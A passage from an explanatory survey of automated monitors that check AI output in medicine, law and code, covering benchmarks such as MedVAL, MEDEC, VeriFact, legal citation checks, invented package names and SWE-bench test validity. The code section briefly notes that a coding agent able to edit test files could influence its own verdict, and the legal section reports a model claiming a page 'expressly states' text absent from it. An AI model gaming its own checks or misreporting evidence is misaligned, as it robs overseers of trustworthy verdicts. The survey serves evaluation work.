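The first two terms penalise wrong grades, and the third penalises a wrong gap between them. Examples that score at least 0.9 stay in the training set. Suppose the generator was told to make moderate errors (δ = 0.67) and the validator grades the clean text 0. If it grades the damaged text 0.33, one level too low, the score is 0.96 and the example is kept. If it misses the errors and gives 0, the score is 0.85 and the example is removed. The filter therefore keeps examples with small disagreements about severity, but removes those in which the planted error never appeared or was too well hidden for GPT-4o to find.

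The researchers then fine-tune another model on the surviving examples to list the errors in a text and assign a risk level. The list follows a second scheme from the doctors, which covers hallucinations, the usual target of such checks, as well as omissions and misplaced certainty, such as overstating how urgent a finding is. But GPT-4o supplied both the errors and the training grades, so the new model learns to apply the doctors' definitions as GPT-4o does and to miss the errors that GPT-4o misses.

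### What the training gained

Twelve doctors graded 840 test outputs without being told which contained planted errors. Average F1 for separating unsafe outputs (levels 3 and 4) from safe ones rose from 66% to 83%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Much of the rise in the five-model average comes from Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, which labeled almost everything safe before training and went from 15% to 81%. The other four averaged 79% before training and 83% after. GPT-4o, the strongest at the start, fell from 86% to 85%. The training made weak models usable as monitors but did little for a strong one on this task.

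Three of the six test tasks appeared in training: answering questions about medication, shortening patients' questions, and summarising X-ray findings. The other three were new: rewriting radiology conclusions for patients, translating hospital summaries into Spanish, and turning a consultation into a note. Aali and colleagues break down the results by task only for the harder job of choosing among all four risk levels, where they report average relative gains of 65% on seen tasks and 84% on unseen ones.

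| Four-level F1 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 35% | 47% |
| Unseen tasks | 35% | 49% |

The gain is about the same on the training tasks and the unseen ones, which is good evidence that the models learned something that applies beyond the three document types they trained on. One unseen task closely resembled a training task, though, since the models had practised on simplified versions of X-ray findings. GPT-4o mini also got worse at grading Spanish translations, and Qwen3-4B got worse at grading consultation notes. All six tasks are medical, so the result shows transfer only within medicine.

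The released version, MedVAL-4B, is small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, which matters when patient records can't leave the hospital. It caught 84% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 25% of safe ones. More than half of the test outputs were unsafe because the researchers planted errors. If only 5% of a hospital's real outputs were unsafe, then at the same error rates about 15% of the outputs it flagged would be unsafe.

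### Finding planted errors in clinical notes

MedVAL mostly checks a text against its source. It is harder to judge whether a clinical note makes medical sense without a source to compare it with. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of this. It contains 3,848 texts, each of which is correct or has exactly one error. The error may be in the diagnosis, the management, the treatment, the drug or the organism identified as the cause of an infection.

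Most of the texts began as questions from medical licensing exams. Annotators wrote the right answer into the story to make a correct note, or a wrong option to make a faulty one. In one example, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game and has a double pulse at the tip of the heart. The faulty note lists the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, but the right diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The other 488 texts are real hospital notes. In half of them, medical students replaced a term with a similar but wrong one. The wrong term had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

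These errors illustrate the case for domain-specific monitors well, because each faulty sentence is fluent and plausible, and spotting the error requires medical knowledge. However, they differ from the errors a deployed assistant makes, because people chose them and put at most one in each note.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to English, Chinese and Arabic in *MedErrBench*. With clinicians, they doubled the list to ten error types by adding mistakes about laboratory values, physiology, histology (the study of tissue), anatomy and epidemiology. The labels cover the type of error and the difficulty of the case, but not the seriousness of the error, which is one of the main things a clinical monitor is supposed to add.

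The best recent results come from *MedGuards* (2026), by Ma, Wang and colleagues. Two copies of a language model read a note separately, and each gives a verdict, its reasoning and a confidence score. If they disagree, a third copy reads the note and both arguments and decides. The system locates the faulty sentence in the same way, then rewrites it in a final step. The table compares the system with the best single models on the simplest task, detecting whether a note contains an error.

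| Test | Best single model | MedGuards |
|---|---|---|
| MEDEC | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| MedErrBench, English | 77.9% | 80.8% |
| MedErrBench, Chinese | 75.0% | 81.5% |
| MedErrBench, Arabic | 71.1% | 72.2% |

About half of the notes in MEDEC's test set contain errors, as do half of those in the English part of MedErrBench, so guessing would score about 50%. Two doctors who read a large part of the MEDEC test set scored 79.6% and 71.6%, and MedGuards scored between them. The doctors agreed on only 69% of the notes they both read, so some of the remaining "mistakes" are probably matters of opinion. None of the models in the table is from the newest generation.

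GPT-5 has the best single-model result on MEDEC, reported in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025). For each note, the system searched the training set for the ten most similar cases and put them in the prompt with their labels. All nine models tested did better with similar cases than with ten random ones. A general model can therefore use labelled errors from a field in its prompt without being trained on them. Similar cases seemed to help most with clinical shorthand and with correct notes that looked suspicious out of context.

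### Checking text against the patient's record

A monitor can know a lot of medicine and still have no way to tell whether this patient had a stent. Chung and colleagues built VeriFact to answer that sort of question. It checks summaries of a hospital stay in three steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into single claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." It splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database.
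2. For each claim, the system retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts from the record, with their dates and the type of note they came from.
3. The language model compares the claim with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed, with a reason.

In the intubation example, staff had intubated the patient for a procedure, according to the nursing notes. VeriFact marked the claim as not supported. The claim was easy to believe because the patient did have septic shock and was intubated, and only the link between the two was wrong.

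The researchers tested VeriFact on 100 patients. On machine-written summaries, its best setting agreed with the clinicians' final labels on 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. The comparison slightly favors VeriFact, because the final labels came from a majority vote and further discussion, which removes much of the noise in single opinions. Most of the statements were also true, and true statements are easy to label. Where at least one clinician had marked a machine-written statement as not supported, agreement between clinicians fell to about a third. Part of that drop comes from how the group was selected, since it includes every statement that only one clinician marked as not supported, but it still means that the labels are least reliable on the errors themselves.

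VeriFact does worse on text that doctors wrote. Even with the two negative labels merged, agreement was about 79%. The doctors had drawn on bedside conversations and on notes from other wards that were missing from the database. Similarly, the monitor may flag a doctor's corrections to a machine's draft. The system also treats the record as true, and records contain diagnoses that people copied forward long after they were disproved.

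Even so, this is probably the best argument for domain monitors in medicine. A generic probe did well on HealthBench's medical answers, but the labels for that test came from web searches, which can't confirm why a particular patient was intubated. VeriFact's advantage comes entirely from its evidence. It uses Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model with no added medical training, and the researchers think the same design could check documents in other fields.

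### When the error is a missing sentence

VeriFact can check only the claims in the summary. When doctors checked consultation notes for Asgari and colleagues, the hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%, and 77% of the major errors were omissions. Even a perfect monitor of the written sentences would have missed all of these major omissions.

Those rates come from one company's note-writing system and will differ elsewhere. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, which places this study at the bottom of the range. A worse system could easily produce more hallucinations than omissions.

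To catch an omission, a monitor has to start from the consultation, decide which statements belong in the note and check that each is there. Deciding what belongs is the hard part, because most of what people say in a consultation should be left out and it takes medical judgement to pick out the rest. A remark about a holiday is usually irrelevant, but it matters if the patient has a fever and the holiday was in a malarial region. There is no obvious reason why a model's uncertainty about the sentences it wrote should reveal that it left out something important. MedVAL at least looks for omissions, since it reads the source as well as the output and has categories for missing claims, comparisons and context.

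### What a good score can hide

In Ahmed and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had almost the same accuracy on MEDEC when the prompt included similar cases, but they would make very different monitors. The false-alarm rate for GPT-5 below is calculated from its accuracy and its recall on each type of error.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 73% |
| Recall | 95% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate | 48% | 21% |

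GPT-5 misses very few errors but flags almost half of all correct notes. In a hospital where few notes contain errors, doctors would soon learn to ignore its flags. GPT-4.1 raises fewer false alarms but misses a third of the errors.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, show that a model with no ability to detect errors can get an F1 score that suggests moderate skill. A model that answers "error" for every note in a balanced test has perfect recall and 50% precision, so its F1 is 67%.

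Zhang and Beheshti's test uses the fact that many faulty notes in these benchmarks have a correct version that differs by one sentence. A model that understands the error should flag the faulty note and clear the correct one, judging each separately. Zhang and Beheshti define the Both-Correct Rate as the share of pairs in which the model gets both notes right. Flipping a coin for each note would score 25%, and always answering "error" would score zero.

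The researchers tested 15 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The Both-Correct Rate is the share of pairs in which a model judges both the faulty and the correct note correctly. Thirteen models averaged below 25%. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the faulty notes and 93% of the correct ones, and got both notes right in fewer than 5% of pairs. On the English exam-based notes from MEDEC, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest Both-Correct Rates, so a hospital that chose a monitor by F1 would have picked one of the models least able to tell faulty notes from correct ones.

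On the same MEDEC notes, when a model flagged both the faulty note and its correct twin, it had usually quoted the faulty sentence in the faulty note. In over a third of these failures, it also quoted the matching correct sentence in the twin and called that an error too. A reviewer who sees a monitor quote the right sentence could easily overestimate its understanding. Telling the models to prefer "no error" when in doubt didn't fix this, and some began flagging too little instead of too much.

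Zhang and Beheshti want benchmarks to report the Both-Correct Rate next to F1, along with what they call the independence ratio:

independence ratio = Both-Correct Rate / (recall × share of correct notes cleared)

The ratio divides the share of pairs a model gets right by the share expected if its success on one twin were independent of its success on the other. For example, a model that catches 60% of errors and clears 60% of correct notes should get 36% of pairs right. If it gets only 27%, the ratio is 0.75, which means it tends to give both twins the same answer. The average in the study was 0.73. The researchers also suggest that hospitals use paired notes as an entry test before considering a model.

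The critique applies most to weak models. A monitor with 77% accuracy, like MedGuards on MEDEC, misjudges 23% of notes. If every note were paired with another, those errors could affect at most 46% of pairs, so the monitor would get at least 54% of pairs right. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, got 42%. The pairs also contain only substituted facts, so the test doesn't measure how well models detect omissions.

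About 56% of MedVAL's test outputs were unsafe, so a model that called every output unsafe would have had an F1 of about 71%. Before training, the models did worse than this, with an average F1 of 66%. Training did improve them, raising their F1 to 83% and their average accuracy from 71% to 81%.

### Whether the monitor needs a medical model

Several studies have found that models trained on medical text make more medical mistakes than general-purpose models, which is surprising if medical knowledge is so important. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports a median of 76.6% hallucination-free answers for general-purpose models and 51.3% for medical ones, although the two groups did about equally well on ordinary measures of performance. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, also found that general-purpose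 models did better. Their test included made-up medical questions and multiple-choice questions where every option was wrong.

These studies compare models that answer questions, not monitors, so they don't show that a generic monitor beats a medical one. A model may write poor answers and still be good at checking a claim against a record, which mostly requires careful reading.

The comparison is also lopsided. Kim and colleagues tested general models that included o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0, which were among the best available at the time. The medical models included MedAlpaca-13B and PMC-LLaMA, which are much older and smaller. Medical training might have improved those models and still left them far behind the general ones.

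Comparisons of similar models as error detectors are more relevant to choosing a monitor's base model, but their results are mixed. Zhang and Beheshti compared five medical models with general models of the same size, and the medical model had the higher Both-Correct Rate in four of the five pairs. MedGemma 27B reached 23%, against 10% for the general Gemma 3-27B, though both rates are below chance. In the MedErrBench tests, medical models did not consistently beat general ones. *MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark of 10,000 medical questions with hallucinated answers, found that general models can outperform medical ones at detecting the hallucinations when they are given the relevant medical knowledge, as a monitor with access to records or guidelines would be.

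Training a model to check for errors may matter more than training it on medical text. On MedVAL's four-level grading, MedGemma-27B scored 48%, slightly ahead of the ordinary Gemma's 46%. MedVAL-4B, a general model then trained on at most a few thousand examples of medical errors, scored 53% with about a seventh of the parameters. A hospital therefore has little reason to pay extra for a base model just because it is medical. It would do better to give several candidates the same records, test them on pairs of its own notes, and let them answer "not sure". *MedHallu* found that this option makes the remaining alarms more precise.

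## Monitors built for law

A legal monitor has one advantage over a clinical one, because legal writing cites its evidence. If the hospital's lawyer asks whether a supplier is liable for a faulty ventilator, the assistant will normally cite court decisions by volume and page, and a monitor can look them up. But even a real decision may not support the answer, because it may have been overruled, be binding only in another state, or address a different question.

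### Kinds of legal error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the faulty citations in American court filings into five kinds.

| Error | What is wrong | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case | A database lookup |
| Mismatched name | The volume and page belong to a different case | A database lookup |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page doesn't support the point | Reading the page |
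| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | A text search |
| Misrepresentation | The decision doesn't support the point | Reading the decision |

Two more kinds of error depend on how courts relate to one another. A later decision may have overruled the cited case, or the case may come from a court whose rulings don't bind the one hearing the dispute. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found both errors in commercial legal research tools. One tool correctly described a ruling by a panel of federal appeals judges but attributed it to the full court, which had overruled the panel.

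Magesh and colleagues check whether an answer is correct and whether its sources support it, and they count it as hallucinated if it fails either test. For example, the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for this is hallucinated, because *Miranda* is about police questioning. A single true-or-false label would either miss the bad citation or suggest that the statement of law was false.

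### Whether law has a ground truth

*The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* makes the more radical objection that many legal tasks, such as answering legal questions or drafting contracts, may have no single accepted answer to compare an output with, because it is often hard to state what the law is when many sources govern it. If a hallucination is a departure from the truth, nobody can reliably measure hallucinations in those tasks. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research products, partly concedes the point, acknowledging that some research questions have no fully correct answer that anyone could write down in advance and that correct answers change when the law does.

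Yet trained readers agree more often than this argument might suggest. Magesh and colleagues had another person relabel 48 answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, and 85% of the labels matched. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) asked three legal analysts whether citations supported the claims attached to them, and all three agreed on 80% to 90% of the citations they all reviewed. But there were only ten such citations in each of two collections, and Verma deliberately studied the clearest kind of support. Even at 85% agreement, about one answer in seven is disputed, so a difference of a few points between two legal monitors means little.

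The objection is strongest against a monitor designed to score whether a legal conclusion is right. It is much weaker against one that reports that the quoted words are missing from page 595, or that a later court overruled the decision. A monitor can make those checks and leave the open questions of law to the lawyer.

### Checking a citation step by step

An error that Magesh and colleagues found in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research illustrates what each check can do. The tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the digital content they created or owned in the online game *Second Life*. Suppose the hospital's assistant repeats this claim in a memo, quotes the words "full intellectual property protection" and cites "487 F. Supp. 2d 593, 595".

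The monitor first has to extract the citation, which is nearly mechanical because the format is fixed. The example refers to volume 487 of a series called the Federal Supplement, and to page 595 of a case that starts on page 593. Deciding which claim the citation is supposed to support takes more judgement, since one paragraph can contain several claims and several citations. When Verma had a language model alter only the claim attached to one citation, it often altered text that belonged to other citations. About 30% of the citations in Verma's collections gave background or recorded a case's earlier history rather than supporting a claim. For *Bragg*, the monitor should extract the case name, the page, the quotation and the claim that the court recognised these rights.

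Next, the monitor matches the citation to a database, compares the case name and searches the cited page for the quotation. These checks are also mechanical, but they are only as reliable as the database. Liu and colleagues used CourtListener, a free collection of American decisions, which returned no result for 132 of the genuine citations in their test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed many of the others by searching elsewhere. Missing entries are a smaller problem in Canada, where one free database covers all the courts. *Bragg* passes every check at this step, because the case exists and the quoted words are on page 595.

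The third step is to check how later courts treated the decision. Commercial databases flag decisions that later courts have overruled or reversed, but CourtListener has no such information. Looking up a flag is mechanical, but interpreting it takes judgement because a court can overrule a decision on one issue and leave the rest intact. A decision without a flag can also mislead. Another tool, Lexis+ AI, presented the "undue burden" test as the current standard for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the source of that test, in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which still stands but describes the old test, so a check on *Reynolds* would have found nothing wrong.

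Treatment checks may even hide errors. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, and they suspected that the software was suppressing flagged citations. If so, the tool removed the citation that would have warned readers but left the overruled rule in its answer. *Bragg* would also pass a treatment check, assuming that no later court has overruled it.

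Finally, the monitor compares the claim with the holding, which is the court's ruling on the legal question it had to decide. The sentence on page 595 begins "Linden announced that it would recognize" these rights, so the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant company, Linden. To catch the error, a monitor has to work out whose position the passage reports and whether that position is part of the ruling. A monitor that checks only whether the page covers the same subject would pass the claim, because the claim and the page share most of their words.

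### How well automatic checkers do

Verma tested the final step on real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. Each model received a paragraph and the cited page, and decided whether the page supported the paragraph's claim. To create errors, Verma replaced some citations with unrelated cases. For a harder test, Verma kept the right case but changed the page.

The 14 model configurations caught between 93% and 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table shows four of the configurations on court opinions, with the ordinary prompt and then with a stricter one with instructions to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic.

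| Model | Wrong pages caught | False alarms | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | False alarms, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 35% | 78% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% | 73% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 68% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 52% | 5% |

The strict prompt raised recall, but it also made the models flag more good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase in these false alarms. If 2% of a firm's citations had this fault, then with the ordinary prompt about 9% of GPT-5.4's alarms would be correct, and about 15% of Claude's. Stronger models have come out since the test, so the exact figures will soon be out of date.

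When GPT-5 failed to flag a citation to the wrong page, about two-thirds of the time it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably believe it. Most of the test citations came with a quotation, and in 92% of GPT-5's misses on these, the quoted words were not on the page. A text search could have caught nearly all of those misses, so a legal monitor should check quotations with a text search and use the language model for claims that a search can't check.

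A wrong page is only a proxy for misrepresentation, since a case cited to the wrong page may still support the lawyer's argument. Some of the substituted pages may also have supported the claim by chance, since the analysts agreed with Verma's labels on only 84% to 88% of citations. True recall may therefore be a little higher than measured.

Liu and colleagues tested the process from extraction onwards, using models that had to find the evidence themselves. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 summaries of holdings written by language models. GPT-5 caught 58% of the errors without search tools and 84% with them, but even with the tools, only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, caught fewer errors (63%), but 76% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations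 in the dataset were faulty, a far higher share than in a careful firm's briefs.

With search tools, GPT-5 caught 95% of misquotations, 83% of misrepresentations and 53% of wrong pages. The figure for wrong pages is low partly because a fifth of the decisions that the models retrieved from the databases had no usable text or no page numbers. The figure for misrepresentations probably overstates GPT-5's ability to detect them. Of the 300 model-written summaries, 258 were wrong, so a checker that flagged every summary would have had perfect recall on that part of the data.

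The agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs. But thorough checking is slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and the median excerpt had two citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations.

### Tests of legal research tools

Some legal companies give the model the evidence before it answers, which should leave fewer errors to catch. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), a lawyer who had relied on the company's assurance of citation accuracy was later fined $3,500.

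Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, were the first to test such claims systematically. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. They put the questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand.

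Lexis+ AI had the lowest hallucination rate of the legal tools, at 17% of the questions, and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest, at 33%, and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over a sixth but gave incomplete answers to 62%, because it searched only a library of practice guides. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

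These rates come from products sold in early 2024 and are weak evidence about what the same companies sell now. The researchers also chose hard questions, so the rates don't estimate how often the tools make errors in everyday use. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain at least one error. The causes of the errors are more useful to somebody designing a monitor. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Errors of reasoning, like the one about *Bragg*, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Those errors can occur even when the tool has found the right document, so a monitor needs to check citations even when the model had the text.

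Vals AI ran a newer test in July 2025, putting 200 questions from law firms to three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The specialist products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. This fits the pattern in medicine, where access to the right records mattered more than a specialised model. All but one of the participants did considerably worse on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 of these.

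Vals AI also had practising lawyers answer the questions without AI. They scored 69% overall, while the four products scored between 74% and 78%. The lawyers may have lost points for writing shorter answers. The test doesn't update the Stanford figures, because vendors took part by choice and could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* that all the market leaders were missing.

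### Which errors reach the courts

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, is the best-known count of AI errors in court. It records the court, the party, the kind of error and the penalty for each decision. By October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Of the American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

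Invented cases are still a risk with newer models. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations for cases that didn't exist or had the wrong name. The share of bad citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. It is therefore still worth checking citations with a simple database lookup.

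But invented cases are overrepresented in court records. An error enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it and a court's decision then discusses the use of AI. Anyone who looks up an invented case will fail to find it, but somebody has to read a real case to notice that it doesn't support the argument. Lawyers also overstated what cases said long before they had AI, so a court may treat a misrepresentation as ordinary bad advocacy. Suppose 100 filings cite an invented case and another 100 misrepresent a real one. If half of the first group and 5% of the second enter the database, it will contain 50 invented cases and five misrepresentations.

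Opposing lawyers can miss even errors that are easy to detect. Verma describes a California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which they apparently learned of the invented citations only when the court raised them. The court declined to order the other side to pay them sanctions, partly because they had not reported the citations.

A monitor designed around the court records would mainly check whether cases and quotations exist, so it would miss false descriptions of real cases. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a recent Delaware example, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations attributed to real decisions. The lawyer who had signed the brief admitted using AI and filed a correction, which removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The court later ordered him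 to pay $2,500. A search for false quotations would have flagged the original brief but passed the corrected one, because the quotation marks were gone.

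## Monitors built for code

The programmer at the hospital asked for a function that merges duplicate patient records. A monitor can check this function by running it, which is impossible for a dose or a legal argument. The evidence then comes from the program's behaviour rather than a model's opinion of it.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, give an example of incorrect code that reads naturally. The model was asked for a program that adds up the odd values at even positions in a list, but its program steps through positions 1, 3 and 5 instead of 0, 2 and 4. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, it returns 1 instead of 12. Neither the model's token probabilities nor its stated confidence ranked a correct program above this one, but running the program once on that list exposes the error to anyone who knows the answer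 should be 12.

Running code takes time and a working environment, so a monitor would normally start with cheaper checks.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The code follows the language's grammar | What the code does |
| Type checking | Operations receive the kinds of value they expect, as far as the checker can tell | Whether they are the right operations |
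| Package lookup | Every package the code needs exists | Whether the package is safe or suitable |
| Static security analysis | The analyser found none of the dangerous patterns it looks for | Other security flaws and ordinary bugs |
| Existing tests | The program gives the expected results on inputs that developers chose earlier | All other inputs, often including the new feature |
| Generated tests | The program gives the results that the test's author expected | Whether those expectations are right |
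| Formal proof | The program meets its specification on every input the specification covers | Whether the specification is right |

Parsing and type checks catch crude mistakes. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examined language models' versions of 212 changes to open-source projects and found that some didn't compile because they used undeclared names. In other cases the model changed nothing. An empty patch passes every check that the original code passed, so a monitor also needs evidence that the model made the requested change.

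### Invented packages

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Anyone can publish on these registries, so an attacker can register an invented name, fill the package with malware and wait for a model to recommend it.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024; USENIX Security 2025) measured how often models invent packages. The researchers gave 16 models two sets of prompts, one drawn from popular Stack Overflow questions and the other written by a language model from descriptions of the most downloaded packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The researchers collected package names from install commands and by asking each model which packages the task and its code required,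 then checked the names against lists from the registries. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were invented, so commercial models had improved little. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. The comparison between the years is rough because Churilov took names from the code rather than asking the models for a list.

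A registry lookup is a much better monitor for invented package names than the model's own uncertainty. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times, and 43% of the names came back every time. Semantic entropy would miss most of those. Asking a model whether a package it named is real is also less reliable than checking the registry. When the researchers tried this, recall was 89% for GPT-4 Turbo and 60% for CodeLlama.

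Even looking up package names in a registry requires some domain knowledge. A Python program that contains "import yaml" is correct, although the package it needs is called PyYAML. An early version of Churilov's study listed 127 names that all five models had supposedly invented, but 26 of them were correct imports of this kind. Modules that come with the language cause the same problem because they aren't in the registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), failing to account for them would have raised the measured hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. Supplying the models with retrieved information cut the true rate to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks names while the model is still generating code.

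Spracklen and colleagues warn that a lookup fails once an attacker has registered the invented name. This seems rare so far. Churilov found that about 1% of invented names were registered as real packages within six months. However, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, so an operator would want to check a package's age and history as well as its existence.

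### Security flaws that tests miss

Suppose the merging function finds a patient by pasting a typed surname into a database command. It passes tests that use ordinary surnames, but someone could read or delete records by typing a surname that contains another database command. A static analyser can detect this flaw without running the program, by tracing the typed text through the code to the database.

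Such analysers raise false alarms because no algorithm can work out, for every program, which paths the data will take. They also miss flaws that leave no suspicious pattern. For example, if the function lets any employee merge any two records because it lacks a permission check, every line in it may be harmless. Functional tests would also pass, unless one of them ran the function as an unauthorised user.

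### What passing tests show

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence from tests. A reproduction test fails on the faulty program and passes after a correct fix, which shows that one example of the reported problem is gone. Regression tests check that older behaviour still works. A test can run a line of code without checking its result, so tests that run ("cover") 90% of the lines may still miss many errors.

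The program under test must not be able to influence the verdict. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment on repairing the interpreter for PHP, a programming language, in which the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests. A coding agent that can edit the test files creates a similar risk.

The best evidence on how often passing code is wrong comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real issues in open-source projects and the projects' tests determine whether they succeeded. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a tool to search for inputs on which a passing patch and the developers' own fix behaved differently. The researchers inspected a sample of the patches the tool flagged and confirmed that 22 of them, or 29%, were wrong. From this they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. Half of the 22 would still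 have passed if the benchmark had run all of the developers' tests.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which people had screened for quality. The researchers then read 100 patches that passed the old tests but failed the new ones. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. In 53 of the 500 tasks, however, the new tests required details specific to the developers' fix, so they could reject a correct alternative.

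Human reviewers are stricter still. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. After an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had actually merged), they would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. The maintainers also rejected working code for poor style, so this figure is not an error rate, but it does show that passing the tests and being ready to use are quite different standards.

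Tests also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. METR's maintainers found valid patches that the tests had rejected in only one of 27 issues, but that sample was small, and OpenAI had deliberately picked suspicious tasks. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of tasks in the newer SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some of that benchmark's tests are too strict, and others accept incomplete fixes.

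### Tests that coding agents write

New code often has no tests, so agents write their own. These tests are a kind of generated monitor, and the main difficulty is determining the correct result to test for. If the same model writes the function and the test, both may reflect the same misreading of the request.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tests work. They collected 82,579 patches that many coding agents wrote for 619 issues. About two-thirds of the patches were wrong according to the official tests. Agents then wrote tests from each issue's description, and the researchers ran those tests on every patch. The last column gives the share of issues for which a test suite reproduced the problem and judged every patch correctly.

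| Agent's model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Issues judged perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 89% | 50% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 67% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 76% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests catch most faulty patches but also reject half of the correct ones. If 20% of an agent's patches were faulty, fewer than a third of the patches these tests rejected would be faulty. For Claude Opus 4.8's tests, the share would be about 44%. The perfect-judgement column understates how good the tests are, because the average issue had more than 130 patches and a single mistake failed the whole issue. Lu and colleagues had also removed the issues that agents found easy to reproduce.

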